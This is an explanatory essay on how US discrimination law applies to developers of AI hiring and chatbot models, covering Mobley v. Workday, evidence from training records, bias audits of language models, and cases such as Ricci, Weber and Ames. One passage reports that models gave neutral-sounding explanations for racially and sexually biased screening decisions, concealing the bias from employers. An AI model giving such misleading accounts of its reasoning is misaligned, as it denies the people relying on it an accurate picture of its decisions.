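Chang is persuasive about the law but treats some disputed facts as settled, especially that Workday's software rejects people before any human looks at them. A trial judge accepted the agent theory assuming that Mobley's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her ruling.

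### Where *Mobley* stands

In 2024, Lin allowed the disparate-impact claims to proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for applicants over forty to join the age claim, and two months later she extended the group to people assessed with tools from HiredScore, which Workday had bought. The scale is unclear because Chang writes that Workday's software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period, while Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, writes that 1.1 billion were rejected.

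Workday has since argued that job applicants, unlike employees, cannot bring disparate-impact claims over age. Two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive notes, but the California court does not. In July 2026, Judge Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point before the rest of the case is finished, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026).

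The applicants now want to sue as nationwide classes over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10, 2026, and asked the judge to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday also argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on and that, for most of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs report the same rejections and lack of replies from 112 employers that had enabled one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

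That last point, if true, is a problem for the plaintiffs because it suggests that the model played no part in some of their rejections. But these are one party's arguments, and the judge will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. Even if she approves the classes, that won't prove that the software discriminates.

### Contracts, credit and housing

Section 1981, a statute from 1866, gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts regardless of race. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that it protects white people too. It covers race and ethnic ancestry, but not sex, age, religion or disability. A plaintiff has to prove intentional discrimination and that the outcome would have been different if not for race. Section 1981 has no minimum employer size, no requirement to go to the EEOC first, and none of Title VII's caps on damages.

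Mobley's Section 1981 claim failed with his other intent claims, but the risk is greater for a developer who trains a model to favour a racial group. Some federal courts allow Section 1981 claims against outsiders who interfere with someone's chance of a contract, so a rejected applicant might sue the developer without claiming that the developer was anyone's agent. Subscribers to a paid chatbot have their own contracts with the developer, so they could sue directly if the chatbot receives each user's race, as some of the training methods described earlier would allow, and deliberately serves some users worse because of it.

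The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers creditors, which under its regulations include businesses that regularly take part in credit decisions, not just the bank that lends the money. The Fair Housing Act prohibits making housing unavailable on a protected ground and doesn't limit this to landlords. SafeRent, which scores prospective tenants for landlords, settled a claim that its program disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Meta settled with the Justice Department in 2022 over an algorithm that decided who saw housing advertisements. Chien and colleagues report that Meta had to stop using traits such as race and sex to target those advertisements, build a replacement system, and pay $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed. Neither settlement is a precedent, but in both cases the company that settled had built the model.

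Plaintiffs can also sue without alleging discrimination. In January 2026, applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates companies that compile reports on people. Chang thinks their lawyers chose this law partly because Eightfold only recommends candidates, which makes it harder to argue that the company is an agent of the employers.

### State law can reach further

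Many states prohibit helping someone else to discriminate. In California, the plaintiff must show that the employer discriminated, that the helper knew the employer's conduct was unlawful, and that the helper gave substantial assistance. Mobley's first attempt at such a claim against Workday failed because he had not identified any employer that discriminated or shown that Workday knew about the discrimination. A written group welfare constraint would help to prove that the developer knew how the model was meant to treat a group, but not that the developer thought an employer would break the law by using it.

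California law also offers a more direct route to holding developers liable. Lin ruled on June 22, 2026 that Workday could be liable under the state's employment discrimination law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that the ruling also allowed claims from people who live and applied for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all have their headquarters in California, so a Texan rejected by a Texas company could have a claim against the developer under California law. State regulations from October 2025 also define an agent as anyone who performs an employer's traditional functions on its behalf, including with an automated system.

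### A hiring tool and a chatbot

A general chatbot is less directly involved in the decision. Chang contrasts *Mobley* with *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case from 2025. A journalist asked ChatGPT a question, got a false answer about a radio host, and realized it was false within about an hour and a half. OpenAI won, and in Chang's terms, the journalist had never handed the decision over to ChatGPT. Chang also thinks a company that only publishes a model's weights, for employers to run themselves, is not anyone's agent.

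The harder cases fall in between. A manager might paste forty CVs into a chatbot and ask which ten people to interview. Unlike the spreadsheet, the chatbot takes part in the choice. The manager is still deciding if they treat its answer as one opinion among several, but if they always follow it, the employer has in practice delegated the decision. Chang would call a vendor in that position an agent, even though a human formally makes the final decision.

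Agency also requires the agent to accept the job, and the developer's own statements can help show whether it did. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2023 that the company neither endorsed nor permitted automated decisions by its models in the high-risk settings they were studying. xAI, by contrast, told a federal court in April 2026 that human resources staff can use its chatbot, Grok, to screen and summarise CVs. A plaintiff would surely cite that statement as evidence of acceptance. The employer could be held liable in either case because it made the decision.

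If a chatbot's users aren't applying for anything, they usually have no refusal to sue over. A chatbot that gives better health advice to women than to men may be a bad product, but federal law gives users no general right to equally good answers.

### Is the model's output protected speech?

A developer might argue that the First Amendment protects its model's output as the developer's own speech. xAI makes this argument in its challenge to the Colorado statute. It says the state would force it to change Grok's answers on contested subjects, and it relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not compel a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

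The free-speech argument is strongest for a chatbot's essays and opinions. If a state required every answer about policing to give weight to one group's interests, it would be regulating a message. The argument is weaker for a score of 61 on a job application, because an employer uses the score to decide what happens to the applicant. The Supreme Court said in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) that Congress can ban racial discrimination in hiring even though an employer then has to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, because the law regulates conduct and affects speech only incidentally. A developer that supplies the scores would struggle to explain why its part deserves more protection than the employer's.

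Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. In a 2025 case against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold at that stage that it was. A developer that calls the output its own message also makes it much harder to argue that a biased recommendation was somebody else's act. Workday relies mainly on that argument, saying it made none of the decisions.

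### What training records can show

Mobley's intent claims failed because he pointed to no facts suggesting that Workday wanted its tools to disadvantage him. He argued that Workday knew about the effects, but proving intent requires showing that the developer acted at least partly because of the effect on the group, not merely in spite of it. Banks and colleagues think proving intent is nearly unworkable for AI because the models are too opaque to show what anyone intended.

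A group welfare constraint is an exception because the developer has written down its purpose. Lin allowed for such written evidence when she said Mobley could ask to revive the intent claims if Workday's documents revealed evidence of discriminatory intent. A court would most likely see three kinds of record.

The loss function, the formula that training minimizes, shows whether the developer named a group and how much weight it received. A line that raises the score for each additional woman on a shortlist is hard to explain except as attention to sex. The training logs are equally important, because they can show whether the floor had any effect. If its multiplier λ fell to zero, the floor changed nothing. The loss function would still be evidence of the developer's aim, but the rejected men would have trouble showing that the floor harmed them.

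A reward rubric, the instructions for whoever grades the model's answers, is easier for a jury to read but weaker proof of effect, because the plaintiff would also need the grades to show how many of them the rubric changed.

Internal messages can be evidence of why the developer fine-tuned the model. If an engineer writes, "The model underrates people who took parental leave, and they do fine once hired," the change reads like correcting an error. The same line of code could read like a quota if the message were instead, "Legal wants 45% women on every shortlist."

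How much of this a plaintiff must prove depends on the statute. Under Title VII, a plaintiff need only show that sex or race was a motivating factor, although an employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages. Under Section 1981 and the age discrimination statute, the plaintiff must show that the decision would have been different without the trait. If the developer has kept the original model, an expert can easily check this by running the original and fine-tuned versions on the same CVs and comparing the lists, which is impossible with a human recruiter. In the hiring example, the comparison identifies the seven people who lost interviews.

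Companies can keep some evidence from plaintiffs. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge in *Mobley* ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to run such tests under their lawyers' direction. This probably does not protect the loss function, because engineers write it to build a product. But a company that relies on privileged test results to show that its model is fair will usually have to disclose them.

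The same judge ordered Workday to produce the reports it gave the government on its own workforce. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so the reports could show whether it knew of disparities.

### What a swap test can show

A plaintiff without access to the training records can still run a swap test on the model. The test resembles the Supreme Court's explanation of causation in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which was to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes. If, across hundreds of CVs, a model reliably selects applicants named Emily for interview and rejects otherwise identical applicants named Greg, something about the name is affecting the result.

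A test that finds unequal treatment does not show why it occurred. The developer may have trained the model to favour women, or the bias may have come from the model's training data. A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, so a difference in how the model treats two names may not be due to race. The plaintiff also needs to test the version the employer used, with the employer's instructions, and show that the employer acted on the output.

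### Which way are language models biased?

In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, which is now several generations old. They had a language model write 70 yes-or-no questions about decisions affecting a person, such as whether to approve a loan, grant a visa or make a job offer. "Yes" was always the good outcome for the person. They then inserted every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial groups, which gave 9,450 prompts, and measured the probability of a "yes".

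Their discrimination score is the difference in log odds from a 60-year-old white man:

score = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p is the probability of a "yes" for the group, and p₀ is the probability for the white man. If p₀ is 50%, a score of 1 means p is 73%.

Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and all four non-white groups, and disfavoured people over 60. When the prompts gave only names instead of stating race and gender, the effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black people was no longer statistically significant. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal, or asking it to think about how to avoid discriminating, removed most of the differences.

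That remedy became less reliable when prompts included more realistic detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, real CVs with the names changed, and asked whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias. The models showed little bias with simple prompts, but interview rates differed by up to 12% after the researchers added ordinary details, such as the company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

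The models gave neutral-sounding explanations for biased decisions, so an employer that reads the explanations would not find the bias. Removing names did not solve the problem either. Karvonen and Marks added a line about an alumni network to anonymous CVs, naming either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white university (Georgetown or Emory), and the models still showed racial bias. Because a university can indicate more than race, the researchers also edited the models' internal representations of race and gender, which they had located using separate data. The gaps shrank to under 2.5% in every test, which is good evidence that race was at least part of the cause.

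Mobley alleges that Workday's tools could infer his race from his Morehouse degree. The models in this experiment tended to favor Black candidates, but that does not rebut his claim, because Workday's tools are different products trained on different data.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then worked out what values would best explain the choices. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, and ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Title VII prohibits discrimination based on national origin, so the result would interest a plaintiff's lawyer. But it is weak evidence, because a forced choice between imaginary deaths is very different from a decision about an accountant's CV.

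Other studies found the opposite bias. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) used embedding models to measure how closely CVs matched job descriptions. The models favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in only 11%. A plausible explanation is that chatbots are trained on human judgments about good behaviour, which may make them overcorrect, while embedding models mostly reflect the text they learned from, but none of these studies tests this. The size of the effect also varies. Karvonen and Marks cite a large earlier study that found gaps of only 1 to 2%, and the uncorrected admissions model described earlier favoured women only slightly.

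A company therefore cannot assume that its model is biased in the direction people expect, or that an earlier audit still describes its current model. A model may also have more than one bias. Claude 2.0 was biased towards women and against older people, so an employer using it could have faced complaints from young men and from 65-year-old women.

### Why favouring the disadvantaged group is a legal risk

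When someone sues under Title VII, there is no exception for a model that favours Black or female candidates, even if some people see that as harmless or overdue. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof. A white man rejected by a biased model can use the same swap test that Mobley could, and he can use the published audits to decide where to look.

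The swap test alone may not be enough for a plaintiff. If the model picked up the bias by accident, the developer can say that no person intended it, and the law is unsettled on whether a model's own use of race counts as disparate treatment. A developer who trained the model to favour the group can't make that argument, because the plaintiff can use the loss function to show purpose as well as the swap test to show effect. A developer who openly protects a disadvantaged group may therefore be easier to sue for intentional discrimination than one whose model harms that group by accident.

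## When does Title VII treat a bias correction as discrimination?

The Supreme Court's main ruling on when an employer may correct a racial gap is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the firefighters' exam case mentioned earlier. No court appears to have applied it to a fine-tuned model, so applying it to AI requires an analogy.

### The New Haven exams

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to captain or lieutenant. A consulting firm had written the exams for about $100,000. Under the city's contract with the firefighters' union, a written test counted for 60% of the score and an oral test for 40%. Many candidates had studied for months. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, spent more than $1,000 to buy textbooks and pay someone to read them onto tape.

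| Exam | Group | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate | Ratio to white rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | |
| Captain | Black | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Captain | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 37.5% | 0.59 |
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | |
| Lieutenant | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0.54 |
| Lieutenant | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0.34 |

All the ratios are far below the four-fifths guideline. The ranking mattered even more than the pass rates, because the city had to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers still on the list. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates ranked high enough to be considered for the seven captain posts. All ten candidates who ranked high enough for the eight lieutenant posts were white.

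Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the promotion exam results, and others if it didn't. The city's lawyer warned of disparate-impact liability. The civil service board split two to two, so the city didn't use the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter, all of whom had passed, then sued the city.

The city argued that it had treated everyone alike, since it had thrown out everyone's results. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because the highest scorers were white. Unless the city had a defence, this was disparate treatment, however good its intentions.

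### A strong basis in evidence

The Court held that an employer needs a strong basis in evidence for believing that it will be liable for disparate impact before it takes race-conscious action to avoid that liability. It took this standard from its constitutional cases, as a middle ground between two simpler rules. It rejected good-faith fear of a disparate-impact suit as a sufficient defence because employers would discard results at the first sign of a gap, and Title VII would push them towards quotas. It also declined to require an employer to prove that it had actually broken the law, because hardly any employer would then correct a bad test voluntarily.

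New Haven did not have a strong basis in evidence that it would lose a disparate-impact case. The gap in its pass rates was enough to begin such a case, but an employer loses only if the test was also not job-related or if the employer refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative. The consultants had studied the jobs in detail, and the city had little evidence that the questions were irrelevant. The city proposed counting the written test for 30% and the oral test for 70%, which would have allowed three Black candidates to be considered for promotion, but it could not show that this weighting would pick good officers equally well.

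Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought the exams were seriously flawed and that the white firefighters had no vested right to promotion. After the ruling, the city used the results, and a Black firefighter, Michael Briscoe, sued over the 60/40 weighting, as the city had originally feared someone would. He had the highest oral score on the lieutenant exam but ranked only 24th overall. In 2011 a federal appeals court let his case proceed.

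The hiring model in the earlier example selects applicants from group B at 0.58 times the rate for group A, almost the same as the ratio on New Haven's captain exam. If the groups are racial, that ratio alone won't justify a race-conscious correction under *Ricci*. The employer would also need evidence such as a study showing that the model's scores do not predict job performance, or a second model that predicts it equally well with a smaller gap in selection rates.

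A developer can get that kind of evidence more easily than New Haven could, because it can train twenty models and test them all on the same CVs, whereas a city cannot try twenty exams on the same candidates. But evidence strong enough to justify the correction would also help rejected applicants from group B prove that the original model was unlawful. An employer that gathers this evidence and then keeps the old model is highly exposed to their claims.

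### Designing a test before anyone takes it

*Ricci* also contains a passage that helps developers. The Court said that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to provide "a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". Nor did the Court question employers' efforts to make sure that every group could take part fairly. An employer runs into trouble when it sets its criteria, people rely on them, and it then discards the results because of race.

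When consultants prepared New Haven's exams, for example, they surveyed firefighters to find out what the jobs involved. They deliberately oversampled minority firefighters so that the questions would not unintentionally favour white candidates. Two of the three members of every oral panel were from minority groups. The majority counted these steps in the exams' favour, though both plainly involved paying attention to race.

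This passage is less binding than the rest of the ruling because the Court did not need it to decide the case. Lower courts have still reached similar results. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white candidate lost a promotion after the department replaced its exam. The appeals court ruled against him even assuming the department partly wanted more racially balanced results, because adopting a new test was different from throwing out the results of an old one. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a more diverse group of applicants, and a man lost the job to a woman. The court did not count the added competition he faced as a legal injury.

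*Ricci* can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, the city's mistake was to take something away from identifiable people who had prepared for a test and passed it. A developer who improves a model before anyone applies does not do this. On the broad reading, the mistake was to make a decision in order to change the racial result, and the timing only made this easier to see. The Office of Legal Counsel takes roughly the broad view, but *Maraschiello* fits the narrow one much better.

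### What the text of Title VII rules out

Three provisions of section 703, the part of Title VII that defines unlawful employment practices, limit what an employer can do.

Under Section 703(j), nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give a group preferential treatment because of an imbalance in its workforce. In the hiring example, group B makes up 40% of the applicants and gets 28% of the interviews. Title VII does not require the employer to raise that share to 40% or any other number. An employer can still be liable if the model causes the gap and fails the later steps, but it can't defend a floor by saying the law requires proportional results.

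Section 703(l) prohibits adjusting scores, using different cutoffs, or otherwise altering the results of "employment related tests" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added it in 1991 to end race norming, the practice of converting test scores into percentiles within each racial group. State employment services had done this with a federal aptitude test during the 1980s, so two people with the same raw score could appear on an employer's list with different results. The ban contains no exception for good motives or for adjustments planned in advance.

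The motivating-factor rule mentioned earlier comes from Section 703(m), also from 1991, which applies to "any employment practice". Read literally, this could cover the decision to redesign a test, since one motive may well be to help a racial group. But the 1991 Act also said that its amendments did not affect affirmative action that was already lawful, and eighteen years later the Court in *Ricci* still left room for race-conscious design. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, finds no sign that the motivating-factor rule has changed how courts treat affirmative action or diversity plans. A plaintiff has to connect the motive to a decision that went against them.

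### The older permission for affirmative action

A correction that counts as a preference may still be lawful. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a training programme at a Kaiser Aluminum plant in Louisiana. Black workers held 1.83% of the plant's skilled craft jobs but made up 39% of the local labour force, largely because craft unions had excluded them. Kaiser and the union agreed to reserve half the training places for Black workers until the two percentages roughly matched. Brian Weber, a white worker, was denied a place while Black workers with less seniority were accepted.

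The Court relied partly on the wording of section 703(j), which says that Title VII does not "require" racial preferences. Congress could have written that Title VII does not permit them either, but it did not. The plan also had the same purpose as the statute, to break down old patterns of segregation. The plan did not unnecessarily harm white workers, because none of them lost a job, they could still get half the places, and the plan would end once the imbalance was gone.

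The Court extended this reasoning to sex in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California county agency had 238 skilled craft positions, none held by a woman. It promoted Diane Joyce, who scored 73 in an interview, over Paul Johnson, who scored 75. The agency's plan set no quota and treated sex as one consideration among several. Johnson was qualified but had no firm entitlement to the post.

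These cases help a developer less than they might seem to. The floor in the hiring example leaves group A with 65 of the 100 interviews, and nobody loses an existing job. But Kaiser's plan addressed a shortage of Black workers in particular jobs at a particular plant, and a vendor that sells one model to five hundred employers cannot know that all of them have such a shortage. The vendor's floor also has no end date unless someone sets one. An individual employer that examined its workforce, documented the imbalance and asked for a temporary floor would have a better argument. No court seems to have decided whether a vendor can rely on its customer's affirmative action plan.

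*Ricci* did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*. In *Shea v. Kerry* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, applied both to uphold an old State Department hiring plan. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), the federal appeals court that covers New York tried to distinguish cases governed by *Weber* and *Johnson* from those governed by *Ricci*. Under *Brennan*, an employer that sets up procedures in advance to increase opportunity may have an affirmative action plan, but an employer that later overrides the results of its existing procedures because of race or sex must meet the *Ricci* test.

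### How much of the permission is left

*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) removed an obstacle for people who challenge preferences. According to the law firm Vedder, Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, lost a promotion at the department to a gay woman, and the department later demoted her and gave her old job to a gay man. Several federal appeals courts had required majority-group plaintiffs like Ames to show "background circumstances", meaning evidence suggesting that their employer was the unusual one that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court rejected this rule because Title VII protects every individual in the same way.

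*Ames* did not involve an affirmative action plan, so *Weber* and *Johnson* survived. But the Court in *Weber* relied heavily on Title VII's purpose of bringing Black workers into jobs that had been closed to them, while the Court in *Ames* relied on the statute's words about individuals. A court that follows the reasoning in *Ames* will probably read *Weber* as narrowly as it can.

*Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield*, decided in March 2026 by the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, suggests how such a court might treat an employer. In the case, described in an opinion by Judge Bove, a New Jersey borough chose Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain, as police chief over Christopher Massey, a white deputy chief. The borough admitted that its council members had considered Rabboh's race and religion, and one of them testified that he would be a better chief partly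 because "he's a minority". The borough said it had other reasons too, including Rabboh's interview and his five-year plan.

The court held that a bare preference for diversity is not a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason for an employment decision, and it sent the case to a jury. The borough also relied on its equal opportunity policy. Bove replied that a valid affirmative action plan must rest on a finding of racial imbalance, explain the basis for that finding, and set a goal and standards for reaching it, none of which the borough's policy did.

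Massey sued under New Jersey's discrimination law and the Constitution, not Title VII, and the appeals court did not decide that the borough had discriminated. But the relevant words of the New Jersey statute match Title VII's, and the same court reached a similar result under Title VII in a 1996 case about a school board that laid off a white teacher instead of an equally senior Black colleague for the sake of diversity. In *Massey*, the court also accepted that valid affirmative action plans still exist. A developer whose only explanation for a floor is that it values diversity would have a weak defense in this court.

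The EEOC also withdrew its support for voluntary affirmative action when it voted on June 29, 2026 to rescind its 1979 guidelines on the practice, effective July 6, according to the employers' association DirectEmployers (2026). Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on the agency's written guidance, but the law firm Littler points out that these guidelines no longer offer that protection. Littler adds that the vote does not reverse *Weber* or *Johnson*, and SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, told its members that both remain binding unless the Supreme Court revisits them.

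### Is a correction a preference at all?

Legal scholars disagree about where the analysis should begin. Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) considers constraints that use race during model training, including one that builds the four-fifths rule into the optimisation. Bent treats such a model as disparate treatment on its face, then tries to defend it as affirmative action. He argues that causation can be tested by removing the constraint, running the model again and seeing whose results change.

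Kim thinks the analysis should start with whether the correction favours anyone, because an employer has to justify a preference only if there is one. Many race-conscious choices do not favour anybody. Suppose supervisors consistently gave Black employees lower ratings than equally productive white colleagues. A developer who removes those ratings from the training data has considered race, but the white applicants who did better under the old data had no right to that advantage. Calling the change affirmative action would imply that the original, biased model was fair.

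Kim also disputes that there is a correct model to compare with. Developers choose the data, the features and what the model should predict, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. She cites experiments by Emily Black and Matt Fredrikson in which removing one person from the training data could change the outcome for someone else. In some settings, this affected up to 7% of the data. If chance can change who is selected, it's hard to say that an applicant would have been selected had the developer ignored race.

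That argument is weaker for fine-tuning than for a model built from scratch, because an expert can compare the fine-tuned model with the original. If the developer replies that fine-tuning without the floor would also have changed some results, the expert can test that too. Suppose group A gets 70 to 74 interviews in each of twenty training runs without the floor, and at most 65 in each of twenty runs with it. The floor clearly reduced the group's interviews, even though nobody can be certain which individuals lost out.

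Kim's starting point still seems better than Bent's. The Court in *Ricci* would hardly have allowed employers to consider race while designing a test if doing so always required an affirmative action defence. But her argument does not protect every correction, and she does not claim that it does. How much it helps depends on when and for what purpose the developer uses the group data.

### Choosing the data

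Developers have the most legal freedom here. In the hiring example, the developer could collect more CVs from successful employees in group B, give more weight to the ones it already has, or drop ratings from managers who underrated people in B. New Haven's consultants oversampled minority firefighters for much the same reason. Section 703(l) seems irrelevant because there are no results to alter yet.

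Choosing what the model predicts is similar. Kim describes a health-care program that used patients' past medical spending to decide who needed extra help. Black patients had received less care than equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated how ill they were. When researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer had the program predict chronic illness instead, it remained highly predictive and the racial gap shrank substantially. An employer could likewise predict which applicants will do the job well instead of which ones managers will like.

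The risk returns if the developer chooses the training data only for the number of interviews it produces. For example, a developer could train the model on thirty mixtures of data and release the version that gives group B 35 interviews. This effectively sets a floor without coding one, and a plaintiff who found the thirty results would make that argument. A developer is much safer with a written reason for distrusting particular data, preferably recorded before anyone saw the selection rates.

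### Setting the training objective

The floor itself is harder to defend, because critics can argue that it is a preference every time the model ranks a group of applicants, no matter when the developer wrote it. On the narrow reading of *Ricci*, the floor might seem lawful because the developer writes it before anyone applies, so the employer discards no results and disappoints nobody who studied for a test.

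*Weber* supports this objection well. Kaiser also adopted its rule before anyone applied for the training programme, and the Court still treated the rule as a racial preference that needed a special justification, so setting a quota in advance does not make it fair test design. The *Ricci* passage is about giving individuals a fair opportunity, but a floor on selection rates can require the model to reach a ratio even if the original scores treated everyone fairly.

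The best reply is that Kaiser considered each worker's race, while a model that uses group data only in training does not receive anyone's race when it is used. Kim considers the legality of this method uncertain. But she has no doubt that a developer would break the law by using racial data to find proxies and then training the model to exclude a disfavoured race, even if the finished model never received anyone's race. It is hard to see why the same technique would not also be racial treatment when it favours a group, especially after *Ames*.

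The answer may therefore depend on how the model meets the floor. If it drops an irrelevant requirement, the developer can say it removed an unfair barrier. If it learns to add points for features that are common in group B but unrelated to the job, it is closer to Kaiser's reserved places. Kim considers a model more vulnerable the more it seems designed to produce proportional results for their own sake, and more defensible the more its designers can give substantive reasons for each change. She thinks methods that guarantee groups a fixed share of the benefits, or a share within a set range, probably violate the law. A four-fifths floor fits that description quite well.

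A minimum accuracy requirement is easier to defend. Suppose the old model rejected 30% of the good candidates from B but only 15% of those from A, and the developer requires it to make fewer mistakes about B. With only 100 interviews, some people from A will lose theirs. But if the new scores are more accurate, those interviews go to better candidates whom the old model had misjudged, which resembles the stronger competition in *Duffy*. Bent writes that any fairness constraint makes a model less accurate overall, which is true if accuracy is measured against the training data, but biased managers may have produced those data.

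A binding floor works like a bonus for group B, so a plaintiff could also challenge it under Section 703(l) as race norming hidden inside the model. The developer would answer that the fine-tuned model produces only one score for each applicant, which nobody changes afterwards. No court seems to have decided whether training a model to give different scores "alters" the results of a test.

### Retraining after a disparity appears

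Most corrections happen after somebody has seen the model's results. Suppose the employer uses the base model in March, notices the 72–28 split, has the developer retrain the model, and uses the new version for a different vacancy in June. *Maraschiello* is the closest precedent for this case. The March results stand, and the June applicants had no right to the old model. The employer's knowledge of the disparity doesn't make the change unlawful, although the new training objective can still be challenged for the reasons above.

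If the employer instead runs the retrained model on the March applicants and withdraws seven invitations, it has done much the same as New Haven, but has also chosen replacements. It would need a strong basis in evidence that keeping the March list would make it liable, and the ratio of 0.58 is not enough.

Applications to hiring software often arrive continuously, so an employer may change its model partway through hiring. It may have already scored some applicants without telling them, and others may have applied under the old model but not yet received a score. Unlike the firefighters in *Ricci*, who bought textbooks and studied for their exam, these applicants didn't prepare for the model, and most know nothing about how it works. On the narrow reading of *Ricci*, their expectations are therefore weaker than the firefighters' were. On the broad reading, this makes no difference if the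 employer rescored them to change the racial result. No court appears to have said when a continuous hiring process counts as having begun. An employer can avoid the question by applying the new model only to vacancies it has not yet advertised.

### Adjusting the outputs

An employer could leave the model alone and change how it uses the scores, for example by interviewing the top 65 applicants from group A and the top 35 from group B. Lipton and colleagues proved that this is the most accurate way to reach the required ratio. It is also the riskiest way under Title VII, because section 703(l) prohibits using different cutoffs for different groups on employment tests.

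The employer might argue that a model that reads CVs isn't a test. Kim thinks this is possible, because such a model relies on a person's history instead of their answers to set questions. The argument would be harder to make for a model that scores a recorded interview or a coding exercise. Even if the argument succeeded, the employer would still have openly sorted individuals by race, which is disparate treatment unless the employer has a defence. Waiting until the results are in increases the legal risk. In *Ricci*, the Court warned that changing the exam's weighting could well have violated section 703(l), and that grouping similar scores together afterwards to help minority candidates would have violated it.

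Balancing the final list may not even protect the employer from disparate-impact claims. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), Black candidates passed a state's written test at 68% of the white rate, but the state then promoted a larger share of Black candidates than white ones. The Supreme Court held that the state could not use its overall promotion rates as a defence against claims by Black candidates the test had eliminated. An employer that uses a biased model for a first cut and corrects the numbers at the interview stage could therefore be liable both to the people the model rejected and to those rejected because of the correction.

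Kim goes further and argues that a finished model should be allowed to receive race as an input. In one example, talented students from one community tend to study engineering, and those from another tend to study finance. A model that gives finance the same weight for everyone will misjudge one of the communities. If it knows each person's community, it can judge both more accurately, without aiming for any particular number from either. Kim argues that this should not count as disparate treatment. She also argues that changing the race on an application is the wrong test of causation, because the law should examine the designers' decision to include race.

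This may be statistically sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made women pay more into its pension fund than men because women, on average, live longer. The average was correct, but the Supreme Court still found that the department had violated Title VII, because the statute protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. A finance graduate whom the model marks down because of her race could make the same complaint, even if the model is right about most people like her.

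## How far do the Supreme Court's colorblindness rulings reach into model training?

The Supreme Court decided *Ricci* under Title VII alone. It did not say whether the Constitution would also allow an employer with a strong basis in evidence to take race into account. Justice Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but wrote that the Court had only postponed "the evil day" when it would have to answer. In his view, disparate-impact law makes employers consider the racial results of their policies and act because of them. He reasoned that because the Constitution bars the federal government from discriminating by race, it must also bar Congress from making employers do so. He predicted a war between disparate impact and equal protection. No other justice joined his opinion, but the Court has since moved towards it.

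### What the Court held in *SFFA*

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Court ended race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. It applied strict scrutiny, which requires a government that classifies people by race to have a compelling interest and to tailor its use of race narrowly to that interest. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that, outside university admissions, the Court had accepted only two such interests. One is preventing imminent danger in a prison, such as a race riot, and the other is remedying specific, identified discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. Roberts found the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, too vague for a court to measure.

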